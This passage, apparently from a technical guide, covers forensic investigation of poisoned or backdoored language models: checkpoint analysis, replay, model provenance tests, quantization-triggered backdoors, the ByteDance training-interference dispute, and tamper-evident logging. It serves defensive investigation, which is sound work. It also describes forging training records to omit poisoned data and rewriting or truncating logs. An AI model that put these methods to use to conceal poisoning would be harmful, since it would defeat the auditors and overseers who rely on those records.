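A released model file usually holds only the weights, while a full checkpoint also holds everything else the training program needs to resume after a crash. An investigator can use each part of the checkpoint.

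| Part | What it is | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model runs on | Testing for the behaviour, comparing versions |
| Optimizer state | Running averages of recent gradients for each weight | Replaying the run, detecting altered training code |
| Step number | How many batches the model has trained on | Placing the checkpoint in the run |
| Learning-rate schedule | How large the updates are at this point | Checking the step number |
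| Random state | The current state of the random number generators | Exact replay |
| Data position | Which sequence comes next | Working out what the model had already read |

Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight. If the weights and both averages take four bytes each, a full checkpoint of a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 156 gigabytes, and a thousand of them take up 156 terabytes. Teams therefore tend to delete most old checkpoints or keep only the weights, which take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. An investigator can still test a weights-only checkpoint for the poisoned behaviour, but cannot resume the run from it exactly.

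Investigators can check file times, step numbers and training metrics against one another. If each step takes ten seconds and the job saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the files should be about 2 hours and 47 minutes apart. If the file for step 41,000 is dated nine hours after the one for step 40,000, the training log should show a pause or a restart. If it shows neither, somebody may have copied or replaced the file. A file time is weak evidence by itself, since copying a file often changes its time and anyone with write access can set the time to any value.

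The contents of a checkpoint file are harder to fake consistently. The step number inside the file should match the one in its name, and the learning rate should match the schedule for that step. The investigator can also run the checkpoint on the next batch in the recorded data order and compare the loss with the value in the training log. If the checkpoint came from another run, the two values will usually differ by far more than rounding error. A careful edit to a few neurons might not change the loss that much, so a matching loss does not prove that the weights are unaltered.

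### Dating the behaviour

If the behaviour persists once the model has learned it, binary search can find its onset. The investigator tests the middle checkpoint of the run. If that checkpoint shows the behaviour, the onset lies in the first half of the run; otherwise, it lies in the second. Each test halves the range, so 1,000 checkpoints take about ten tests. With 1,000 steps between checkpoints and 1,024 sequences per step, this narrows the onset to an interval in which the model trained on 1,024,000 sequences. If a record of the data order survives, the investigator can list the documents in those sequences.

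Every checkpoint needs the same test, with the same prompts, the same sampling settings and a threshold fixed in advance. If a checkpoint misbehaves in 5 per cent of its answers, the investigator needs 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A single wrong result can send the search into the wrong half of the training run. If each test has a 95 per cent chance of being right, all ten tests in a search will be right only 60 per cent of the time, so it is worth repeating doubtful tests and checking several checkpoints on either side of the one the search identifies.

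The search finds when the behaviour became measurable, but the first poisoned document may have appeared much earlier, given the delay that Souly and colleagues saw in their largest models. Suppose an attacker's 250 documents are spread evenly over a run with 1,000 checkpoints, and the behaviour appears after the hundredth document. The search will lead to an interval around checkpoint 400, which contains at most one poisoned document. The other 99 are scattered through the roughly 400 million sequences before it. An investigator should therefore treat the onset as the latest possible date for the first poisoned document and search all the training data used up to that point.

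Some poison has no measurable effect until later training activates it, as Hu and colleagues found with clean fine-tuning. To detect such poison, investigators can give each checkpoint the same short fine-tuning on trusted data before testing it. Most developers can afford ten such runs.

Binary search can also go wrong if the behaviour comes and goes. Suppose it appears at checkpoint 200, fades by 450 as the model trains on clean data, and returns at 700. The first test, at checkpoint 500, finds nothing, so the search moves to the second half and settles on 700. That onset is real, but the investigator has missed the earlier one and may also miss the documents behind it. Testing every fiftieth checkpoint first takes 20 tests and would reveal both, though it could still miss an episode shorter than 50 checkpoints. Recording a number instead of a yes or no, such as how much probability the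 model gives to the attacker's output after the trigger, also helps because a gradual rise and fall then shows up on a chart.

### Replaying part of the run

An investigator can check whether the recorded data and settings produced a checkpoint by loading the previous checkpoint, training on the recorded batches with the recorded settings, and comparing the result with the saved checkpoint. Replaying one interval out of 1,000 takes about a thousandth of the compute used in the original run. The comparison should include the optimizer state. For example, if altered code doubled every gradient, Adam would largely cancel the change when it updated the weights, but its running average of the gradients would double and its running average of the squared gradients would quadruple.

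The investigator can also change one thing and replay again. *PaLM* (2022), by Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, describes doing this while training Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, when the training loss jumped suddenly about 20 times. The researchers prevented the jumps by restarting from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each one and skipping a few hundred batches. That test alone would have suggested that the data was the only cause. The researchers also trained on the same batches from a different, earlier checkpoint, and the loss did not jump. They concluded that the jumps came from the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the model.

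Researchers first developed replay as a formal check for disputes over stolen models. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that developers save checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the training settings and a record of which data went into each batch. To check a developer's claim to have trained a model, a verifier would save computing time by replaying only the intervals where the weights changed most, and would accept each one if the resulting weights were within a set distance of the saved ones. Jia and colleagues reasoned that a thief with only the final model would have to invent the earlier checkpoints and would probably leave a large jump in the weights somewhere.

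*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) applied the same idea to the data. In its proof-of-training-data protocol, the developer commits to digests of the training data, code and checkpoints before handing them over. The developer also commits to a random seed, which limits the freedom to pick convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. A model briefly does better on text it has just trained on, so the verifier checks whether a checkpoint's loss has fallen more on the sequences from the last interval than on unseen text. If it hasn't, the model probably did not train on those sequences when the developer claimed.

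An investigator can use this last test to find when poison entered the training data. The investigator measures the loss on each of a few suspect documents at successive checkpoints and looks for a sudden drop followed by a partial rise. The test is less useful against somebody hiding poison, because it checks only the documents that the developer listed. A few hundred unlisted documents among millions would hardly affect the result, and the investigator would have to replay the full interval of training to expose them.

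### Forged training records

Researchers soon found ways to defeat proof-of-learning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced false records for a finished model with less computing than honest training takes. They invented a series of intermediate checkpoints and altered the training data slightly so that each replay landed within the permitted distance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that changing the verifier's settings defeated most such attacks, but they then devised attacks that needed less computing and worked across many settings. They concluded that proving such a scheme secure would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

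For a poisoning investigation, the more worrying forgery alters the record of a real training run. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a developer can often find a substitute batch that omits a given sample but changes the weights almost exactly as the real batch did. An insider could use such substitutes to write a training record that omits the poisoned documents, and a replay would match that record to within the tolerance.

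In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues gave conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same weights. Every checkpoint they sampled met those conditions, including some that the earlier method would have counted as forgeable. They also found that the small errors left by an approximate forgery grew as training continued. Requiring an exact match would therefore defeat this forgery, but most training runs cannot be repeated exactly.

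### Why replays differ, and how to make them exact

The main obstacle is rounding. A computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, because it cannot store 100,000,001. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. AI chips split each long sum among thousands of small processors, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary with the chip model, the number of chips and the software version, and sometimes from one run to the next. The resulting differences are tiny at first but can grow, because each training step builds on the last.

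An investigator who cannot reproduce a saved checkpoint exactly has to decide how close is close enough. The simplest way is to replay the same training interval several times on the original type of hardware and measure how much the results differ. If the saved checkpoint lies well outside that range, the record of the data, settings or software is wrong.

Several groups have shown how to remove the variation. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) calculate at higher precision than the model needs, round the results, and record which way to round in close cases so that a verifier can do the same. They reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a library that fixes the order of every calculation on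 any chip. If two parties run the same job and get different results, they compare digests to find the first step where their results differ, then the first operation in that step that differs. A referee recomputes only that operation.

The same problem affects behaviour tests on finished models. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. The server was grouping requests into batches of varying size, which changed the order in which numbers were added. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected this order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

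These methods will mainly help with future incidents, since the developer has to use them during the original run. For a model already trained with ordinary software, an approximate replay is usually the best an investigator can do.

### When somebody alters the training code: the ByteDance dispute

A replay can expose altered training code as well as altered data, provided the investigator installs a fresh copy of the software, because replaying inside the original container might run the same altered code again. A dispute at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, involves allegations of altered training code. Chinese media often call it a "poisoning" case, although most of the allegations concern code.

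ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). The company denied any effect on its business or its large models, and said that online rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated". In a notice the next month, it said that the interference took place in June and July and that the intern acted out of frustration over how computing resources were allocated (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*). ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. A Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November 2024.

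The former intern, Tian Keyu, repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to an unnamed insider cited in the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*. In an October 2026 podcast, he admitted interfering with another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He said he had objected to how that intern treated colleagues, and denied touching anyone else's experiments.

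Within a day, former colleagues published a much longer list of allegations, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026) describes. They allege that the interference lasted from March to July 2024 and affected two projects. They say Tian mixed random noise into the weights of a model that one project relied on, then rescaled the weights so that their overall size looked normal. They also say he replaced files in PyTorch, the software that ran the training, and reset the files' modification times. One alleged change replaced a fixed random seed with the current time in nanoseconds. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compared the two accounts on 13 October.

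The court's decision so far covers less than either side's account. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The 13 October article adds that the court rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. 虎嗅网 attributes the news of that rejection to Tian. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. A ruling on breach of contract does not establish that the colleagues' technical account is correct.

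If the colleagues are right about the methods, simple checks would have caught some of them. They say the first project recovered when its lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the weights. Comparing the digests of the shared and public copies would have revealed the difference without weeks of failed training. The same comparison works for an installed PyTorch file, and resetting the file's modification time does not change its digest. The clock-based seed would be harder to deal with afterwards, because unless the program logged each seed value, nobody could recover the order in which the model read its data and replay the run exactly.

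### Comparing two sets of weights

Even without the training data or the optimizer state, an investigator can subtract one version's weights from another's. Saving a model in a different file format changes the file's hash even if every weight stays the same, so the first step is to compare the versions one matrix at a time. The pattern of differences can then suggest how the model was changed from one version to the next.

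| Difference between the versions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| None, although the file digests differ | Somebody saved the model again or split the file |
| Nearly every weight differs slightly | Further training of the whole model |
| The difference in each changed matrix has low rank | Low-rank fine-tuning, merged into the weights |
| Only a few neurons or a single matrix differ | Direct editing, or training restricted to that part |
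| No weight differs by more than a rounding step | Conversion to a less precise number format |

A matrix has low rank if it is the product of two much smaller matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune a model, limits the change in each matrix it modifies to this form, and the small matrices make up an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 change is determined by 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Ordinary training rarely produces a low-rank change, so finding one is good evidence that somebody merged an adapter into the model. If the training records mention no adapter, the investigator should look for another fine-tuning job.

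Comparing checkpoints requires an earlier version known to be good, and the oldest surviving version may already have the backdoor. Investigators also can't determine the purpose of a change from the numbers alone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating weight comparison and similar techniques as indicators rather than proof of a cause.

### Which other models descend from the poisoned one

Lineage records are often incomplete, particularly after a model leaves the company that trained it. Statistical tests can fill some of the gaps by comparing the models directly.

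If the investigator has both sets of weights, the order of the neurons can help show whether the two models are related. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, so similar neurons in two independently trained models should match in position only by chance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, measure how similar two models are, then repeat the measurement with many randomly reordered copies of one of them. If the models are independent, the original order has a one in 1,000 chance of matching better than all of 999 reordered copies. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models and identified every related pair, including ones where somebody had fine-tuned a model further.

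A person hiding a model's origin could defeat that test by shuffling the neurons, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second test, which first matches neurons by how they respond to the same inputs. It still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, though it doesn't give exact probabilities as the first test does.

Other tests use only a model's outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena give two models the same short prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They compare this rate with the rate for models known to be unrelated. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the derivations they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. An investigator could use the test to list models to examine, but up to one in ten would be listed by mistake.

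Developers who kept a record of their training data's order can use stronger evidence. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether a suspect model assigns higher probability to a developer's training documents the later they came in that developer's run. Since the developer shuffled the documents at random, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of public models, the chance of seeing so strong a pattern in an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less for all but six. The method requires access to the probabilities the suspect model assigns to text, either directly or through repeated prompting.

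These tests all detect whether models are related, but two models that share a parent can look as closely related as a parent and child. A match therefore doesn't show whether a model branched off before or after the poison took effect. The weight tests will also miss a model trained from scratch on the poisoned model's answers. Investigators still need to test each related model for the behaviour, and a model that passes may still have it but show it only with a different prompt.

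### Whether the deployed model is the approved one

Investigators can answer this question with digests and signatures on model files if the company deploys exactly the file it approved. But engineers often change the file before deployment. They may quantize the model to save memory, storing its weights with fewer bits, and some merge several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. Either step changes the file's digest.

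The best check is to repeat the conversion on the approved weights, using the same tool version and settings, and compare the digest of the result with that of the deployed file. If the digests match, the deployed weights came from the approved model. For a merge, the investigator needs all the source models and the share given to each. Each source also needs checking, because one backdoored model can pass its backdoor on to the merged version.

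If nobody kept the quantization settings, the investigator can still do a weaker check, which is whether rounding could account for the changes in the weights. The simplest kind of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14, and no weight can move by more than 0.01. If the deployed file has 0.20 in that position, rounding cannot explain it. Some popular methods adjust other weights to compensate for rounding errors, so for those the investigator has to repeat the whole conversion, using the same sample text if the tool used any.

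A model can become harmful even when it is quantized correctly. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues first trained a model to misbehave. They then worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and retrained the full-precision model to behave well while keeping the weights within those limits. The full-precision model passed tests, but quantizing it brought the bad behaviour back. Nobody had swapped any files, and a check of the conversion would have passed. A team that approves a model at full precision therefore has to test the quantized version as well.

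A customer who rents a model can compare only its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested whether answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models came from the same distribution as answers from the weights Meta had released. Eleven of the services differed. Quantization or a different software setup might explain the differences, so a difference alone does not show that anyone dishonestly substituted a model. A match would not rule out a backdoor unless the prompts happened to include the trigger.

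An outside investigator also has to show which version gave the harmful answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record tying an observed behaviour to the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Without one, a regulator may have only a transcript and a version name that the provider reported.

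## Making logs and timestamps tamper-evident

Most of the records described so far sit on machines where somebody with administrator rights could have edited them. That person could delete the log lines about a change to a dataset, then restore the file's earlier modification time. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008) that an experienced attacker often attacks the logging system first. A tamper-evident log lets a later reader detect such edits, though it does not prevent them.

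### Chaining the entries together

The simplest design is a hash chain. The logging program stores a digest with each entry and computes it from the new entry and the previous digest:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the i-th entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each digest therefore depends on every entry up to that point. The table shows an invented log, with digests shortened to four characters, before and after an intruder changes the name of the approving account in entry 2.

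| Entry | Text | Original digest | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:40, account build-bot pushes commit e90b | 7a3e | 7a3e |
| 2 | 09:52, account jlee (now "asingh") approves e90b | 19f0 | 84bb |
| 3 | 09:53, job 3104 starts | c5d2 | 0e67 |

The third digest changes even though nobody touched the third entry. If the intruder edits only the text, anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the stored digests 19f0 and c5d2 no longer match, starting at entry 2. A more careful intruder also replaces them with 84bb and 0e67, which makes the log consistent again. Then only someone who kept a copy of c5d2 elsewhere can tell that an entry has changed. That copy alone does not show which entry it was, but a copy of 7a3e as well would show that the change came after entry 1, so saving copies more often narrows the search.

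Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the intruder deletes entry 3, the digests of entries 1 and 2 are still correct, and the file shows no trace of a third. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. It is useful to intruders because the newest entries cover the minutes just before the break-in.

### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), limited what an intruder can forge by giving the logging program a secret key that it replaces after each entry. The program shares its starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only a holder of the key can produce, and then the next key. In simplified form:

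Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Cⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

The program then erases Aⱼ. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds only A₅₀₁ and cannot work out any earlier key. The intruder can delete old entries but cannot write valid replacements. The trusted machine can compute every key from A₀ and check every code. Entries from 501 onwards are not protected, because the intruder holds the keys and controls what the program writes.

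Changing keys make truncation harder to hide. If an intruder cuts the log back to entry 480, the next valid entry would need A₄₈₁, which the machine has already erased, so any entries the intruder adds will fail verification. But a log that stops at 480 could also come from a machine that had nothing more to record, so whoever checks it has to know how many entries to expect. Schneier and Kelsey have the program write a final entry when it closes a log, which exposes a log cut short before closing, but a log still in use has no final entry yet. Ma and Tsudik merge each new code into one running code for the whole log and erase the separate codes, so an intruder who deletes entries cannot remove their contribution from the running code. However, checking one entry then requires checking all of them.

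Ma and Tsudik also found that checking only the last code can miss tampering. The intruder who arrived after entry 500 can alter entry 300, recompute the chain from there, and write entries with valid codes from 501 onwards, so the latest code passes. But the codes stored with entries 300 to 500 are now wrong, so an investigator who has the starting key should check every code.

### Copies the intruder cannot reach

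Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires write-once media, such as recordable discs or paper printouts, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Some cloud storage services now offer similar protection by blocking all accounts from deleting a file before a set date.

If the network is reliable, the logging program can immediately copy each entry to another machine. That machine needs its own administrators and passwords, since an intruder who controls the company's login system may otherwise control both copies. Sending only the latest digest takes 32 bytes and keeps the log confidential, but a digest cannot restore a deleted entry. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record one another's digests, which would force an intruder to alter several logs at once.

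### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is slow to check. An investigator who holds only the latest digest of a log with 80 million entries must compute about 40 million hashes, on average, to confirm that one entry is in the log. Merkle trees need far fewer hashes and can also locate an altered row in a dataset. In the table, D(3) is the digest of entry 3, and D(1–4) is the digest that covers entries 1 to 4.

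| Level | Digests |
|---|---|
| Top | D(1–8) |
| Third | D(1–4), D(5–8) |
| Second | D(1–2), D(3–4), D(5–6), D(7–8) |
| Bottom | D(1), D(2), D(3), D(4), D(5), D(6), D(7), D(8) |

Suppose the investigator trusts the top digest, D(1–8), and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The operator sends the entry and an inclusion proof consisting of D(4), D(1–2) and D(5–8). The investigator hashes entry 3 to get D(3), combines it with D(4) to get D(3–4), combines that with D(1–2) to get D(1–4), and combines that with D(5–8). If the result equals the trusted top digest, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the operator sent it.

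Each level of the tree adds one digest to the proof, so doubling the log adds just one digest. A proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 digests, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per digest, the proof takes 640 bytes.

An inclusion proof covers the log at one moment, and a dishonest operator might later build a different tree. A consistency proof rules this out by showing that the newer log begins with the whole of the older one. Suppose the investigator kept the top digest from when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends D(1–4), D(5–6) and D(7–8). The investigator first combines D(1–4) with D(5–6), which must give the old top digest. The investigator then combines D(5–6) with D(7–8), and D(1–4) with the result, which must give the new top digest. If the operator had altered any of the first six entries, no set of three digests would pass both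 checks.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), measured how well this works on real logs. They collected four million events from 13 university servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. A proof for a randomly chosen entry averaged about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. This was larger than the calculation above suggests, partly because each digest carried 20 bytes of labels for searching. One processor core added 1,750 events a second and spent more than 80 per cent of its time on digital signatures. With another machine doing the signing, it would have added 10,500 a second. Either rate was fast enough, since the servers had produced only about ten events a second. Storage was more of a burden, because the tree took up 13.6 gigabytes in addition to the log's 14.

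The labels also help when a company has to delete old entries to save space or comply with a retention rule. In one test, Crosby and Wallach removed about 98 per cent of the log, keeping only the events from a single server. The operator could still prove that it had removed no events from that server. Labels can also show that the operator has handed over every entry that matches a search, such as every entry for a particular training job.

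### Operators who show different histories

An operator who signs the log can keep two versions of it. The version shown to the investigator lists the approved dataset for job 3104, while the version shown to customers lists a different one. Both have valid signatures and proofs, so the investigator and customers won't notice a problem until they compare top digests. Crosby and Wallach therefore have people who use a log pass the signed digests they receive to independent auditors, who demand consistency proofs between the digests. Crosby and Wallach warn that an operator who knows nobody will check a digest can tamper with the entries under it.

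Public logs of this kind began in web security with Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the aim is for browsers to eventually refuse unlogged certificates, so that website owners can spot any issued without their knowledge. The IETF's July 2026 draft, *Merkle Tree Certificates*, would go further by putting the inclusion proof, with signatures from several independent parties, in the certificate itself.

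A witness is a party other than the log's operator that keeps the last checkpoint it saw from each log (the signed top digest and the number of entries). When the operator asks it to sign a newer checkpoint, the witness first requires a consistency proof. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* says that one honest witness is enough to show that nobody has rewritten a log, but it takes several to rule out two parallel histories. It also reports that trusted volunteers around the world were running 15 small devices built for witnessing.

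The number of witness signatures a log requires affects whether its operator can show different histories to different people. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a log that needs signatures from two of three witnesses, which adds less than a second to each update. To show two histories, the operator would need two signatures on each, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If three of ten signatures were enough, separate groups of three honest witnesses could each sign a different history. Valsorda's remedy is to provide signatures from at least eight of the ten to the people who monitor the log. Any group of three must then include one of those eight, because at most two witnesses are left over.

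Rekor, run by the open-source project Sigstore, is the log most relevant to AI pipelines, because software developers use it to record signatures on code and attestations. Its second version replaced a single log with a new one each year. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* listed built-in witnessing as future work, but NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes it as a feature of the new version, so an investigator should check whether the checkpoint carries witnesses' signatures. The new version also has no search index and does not store attestations, so a team should keep its own copy of each attestation and inclusion proof next to the model file.

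The software that checks the proofs can be faulty too. According to OSV's *GO-2026-4309* (2026), Cosign, Sigstore's main checking tool, accepted any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions, even one that did not belong to the file being checked. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in another Sigstore library that let a single compromised log satisfy a rule requiring several logs. If somebody verified a model with an affected version, the investigator should repeat the check with a corrected one.

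Witnesses need only digests, so a company can use them without publishing its training logs. But an inclusion proof also reveals the digests of some individual entries, which can give away their contents. If an entry contains only an account name and "approved", an outsider can hash every likely combination until one matches the digest. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a hash-chained training ledger, avoids this for the model weights it records by adding a secret random number before hashing.

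### Trusted timestamps

An intruder who controls a machine's clock can make it record any time, so the time in an important record should come from an outside party. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also known as RFC 3161, sets out the usual method. The company sends only the digest of a file to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back. The company can also include a random number that the authority must return in its reply, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

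The signed reply, or token, shows that the digest existed by the stated time. The standard forbids the authority from identifying the requester in the token. A token may also state how accurate its time is. If one token is accurate to one second and another to two, an investigator can normally tell which came first only if their times are more than three seconds apart.

A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain time. A data supplier that has to scan a dataset for poison in March could therefore send last year's scan report with a new, valid timestamp. To prove that a record is not older than it appears, its maker has to include a value that nobody could have known earlier, such as the digest of the newest block in the Bitcoin blockchain, which gains a block about every ten minutes. If a report includes a value from 09:00 and has a timestamp of 10:00, it was put together within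 that hour.

Even then, the supplier might have pasted the new value into an old report. It is safer to make the work depend on the value, for example by using it as the random seed that selects which documents to scan. The supplier then cannot choose the sample until the value is public.

### Three days with an intruder

In a hypothetical case, a training cluster keeps its log in a Merkle tree and publishes the top digest through a witnessed public log every hour, on the hour. An intruder has administrator rights from 14:20 on Monday 9 March until 14:20 that Thursday, and the cluster publishes 72 digests during that time.

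| Entries written | What the investigator can rely on |
|---|---|
| Up to 14:00 on Monday | The entries have not changed since before the break-in |
| 14:00 to 14:20 on Monday | Very little, because the intruder could change them before the 15:00 digest |
| 14:20 on Monday to 14:20 on Thursday | Each entry has stayed the same since the next hourly digest, but may have been false from the start |
| After 14:20 on Thursday | The entries are as reliable as the machine, if the intruder has really gone |

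Digests published during the break-in are still useful because they expose any later changes to the log entries they cover. If the entry for a poisoned upload went into Monday's 19:00 digest, the intruder cannot remove it on Wednesday without detection. To hide the upload, the intruder has to falsify the log within the hour, before the digest is published and before knowing what else an investigator might find.

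The 20-minute gap depends on how often the cluster publishes a digest. If it had published one a day, at midnight, the gap would have been 14 hours and 20 minutes. Keys that change with every entry would protect the entries from most of the gap, since the intruder could cut them off the end of the log but not rewrite them. The logging program could also send each entry to another machine immediately.

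The investigator's biggest problem is establishing when the break-in happened, because the intruder may have changed the entries that would show it. If other evidence suggests the intruder could have arrived as early as Saturday morning, the last safe digest is the last one published before then. A person or an alarm also has to watch for missing digests. Otherwise, an intruder who switches off publication at 15:00 has three days to rewrite everything logged since 14:00.

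### Tamper-evident training pipelines

Researchers have begun to build these tools into training pipelines. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that work on lineage is moving from editable logs towards records that outsiders can verify. The systems differ mainly in how much of the training run they record.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes FG-Trac, which puts training log entries into a Merkle tree and writes only the root hash to a blockchain. The blockchain record stays the same size however long the run lasts, although the log grows in proportion to the number of events. *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes a design in which each stage of the pipeline signs its output, and the training program will not start if the dataset's root hash does not match the signed one. This would prevent training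 on labels flipped after the signing stage.

*OVIG* (2026) publishes digests of the starting model and dataset, along with the training rules, before the run begins. A committee can then work out in advance which batches the run should use and replay parts of the run afterwards. This makes it much harder for an insider to falsify the training record with substitute batches, because the record would have to match a schedule that was already public. *Training Witnesses* (2026) produces evidence for the training steps and streams it directly to an outside verifier, because there is too much to store on the training machine. Once the verifier has the evidence, it is also out of an intruder's reach.

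These systems still rely on the training machine to record its own actions accurately. Some processors can reduce that reliance by providing a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. The processor computes a cryptographic hash of the software that starts up there and signs it with a key protected by the hardware.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that combines this hardware with a modified version of Rekor. A program running beside the pipeline hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage. When the stage finishes, the program signs those digests and the processor's measurements with a key created inside the protected area. The signed record also includes the digest of the previous stage's signed record, so an investigator can trace a model back to the original data one stage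 at a time.

In preliminary tests on two small language models, Atlas slowed training by less than 8 per cent. At that rate, a 30-day run would take up to 2.4 days longer, but the tests were short fine-tuning jobs and large training clusters may behave differently. Spoczynski and colleagues cite other researchers who fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 inside protected hardware with a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. The time needed to verify Atlas's records grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut that time by up to half.

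Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the AI chips, where most of the training takes place, but support for attesting the chips themselves was still limited. It also does not address physical attacks on the hardware, or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. A cloud provider might face both from a malicious employee in its data centre.

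Hardware attestation can also miss changes made during a run. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) explains that the signed evidence describes how the protected area was set up and cannot by itself show whether it later changed. If approved software loads a poisoned component halfway through, as the TanStack release workflow did from its cache, the evidence from start-up still looks correct. The paper argues that the hardware should also prove that the approved operation ran and that no other code wrote to its output.

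Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, and they need no special hardware. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses them to show which batches and updates went into a fine-tuned model. But *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage* cites an overhead of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, a very simple model. For a ten-minute job, that would be 3.6 to 29 days. Hardware attestation therefore seems more practical for large models at present, despite its gaps.

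### What no log can establish

A tamper-evident log can show that an entry has not changed since it was written, but not that it was true. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program can feed garbage into their log. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* says that its ledger protects the records but does not prove that the training calculations behind them were correct. If a labelling tool logs "reviewed by two people" for files that nobody opened, the log's integrity proofs will still pass. An investigator can test such an entry only against other evidence, such as how long the reviewers had the files open.

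A log can also be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. Unbroken numbering means that nobody removed an entry, but a job that a researcher started by hand may never have been logged. The hardware records in Atlas likewise cover only the stages that run through Atlas, so investigators still need to compare the log with the cluster's job records.

A valid signature proves that somebody used the key, but not that the owner did. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out that attackers can hide their traces in CI/CD logs but cannot delete an entry from a public transparency log, so an owner who watches for unexpected entries soon learns that the key was stolen. NVIDIA wanted to check the Rekor log for signatures made in its name that did not come from its own releases, but found that the first version grew about 50 times faster than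 it could be scanned. The second version made such monitoring feasible.

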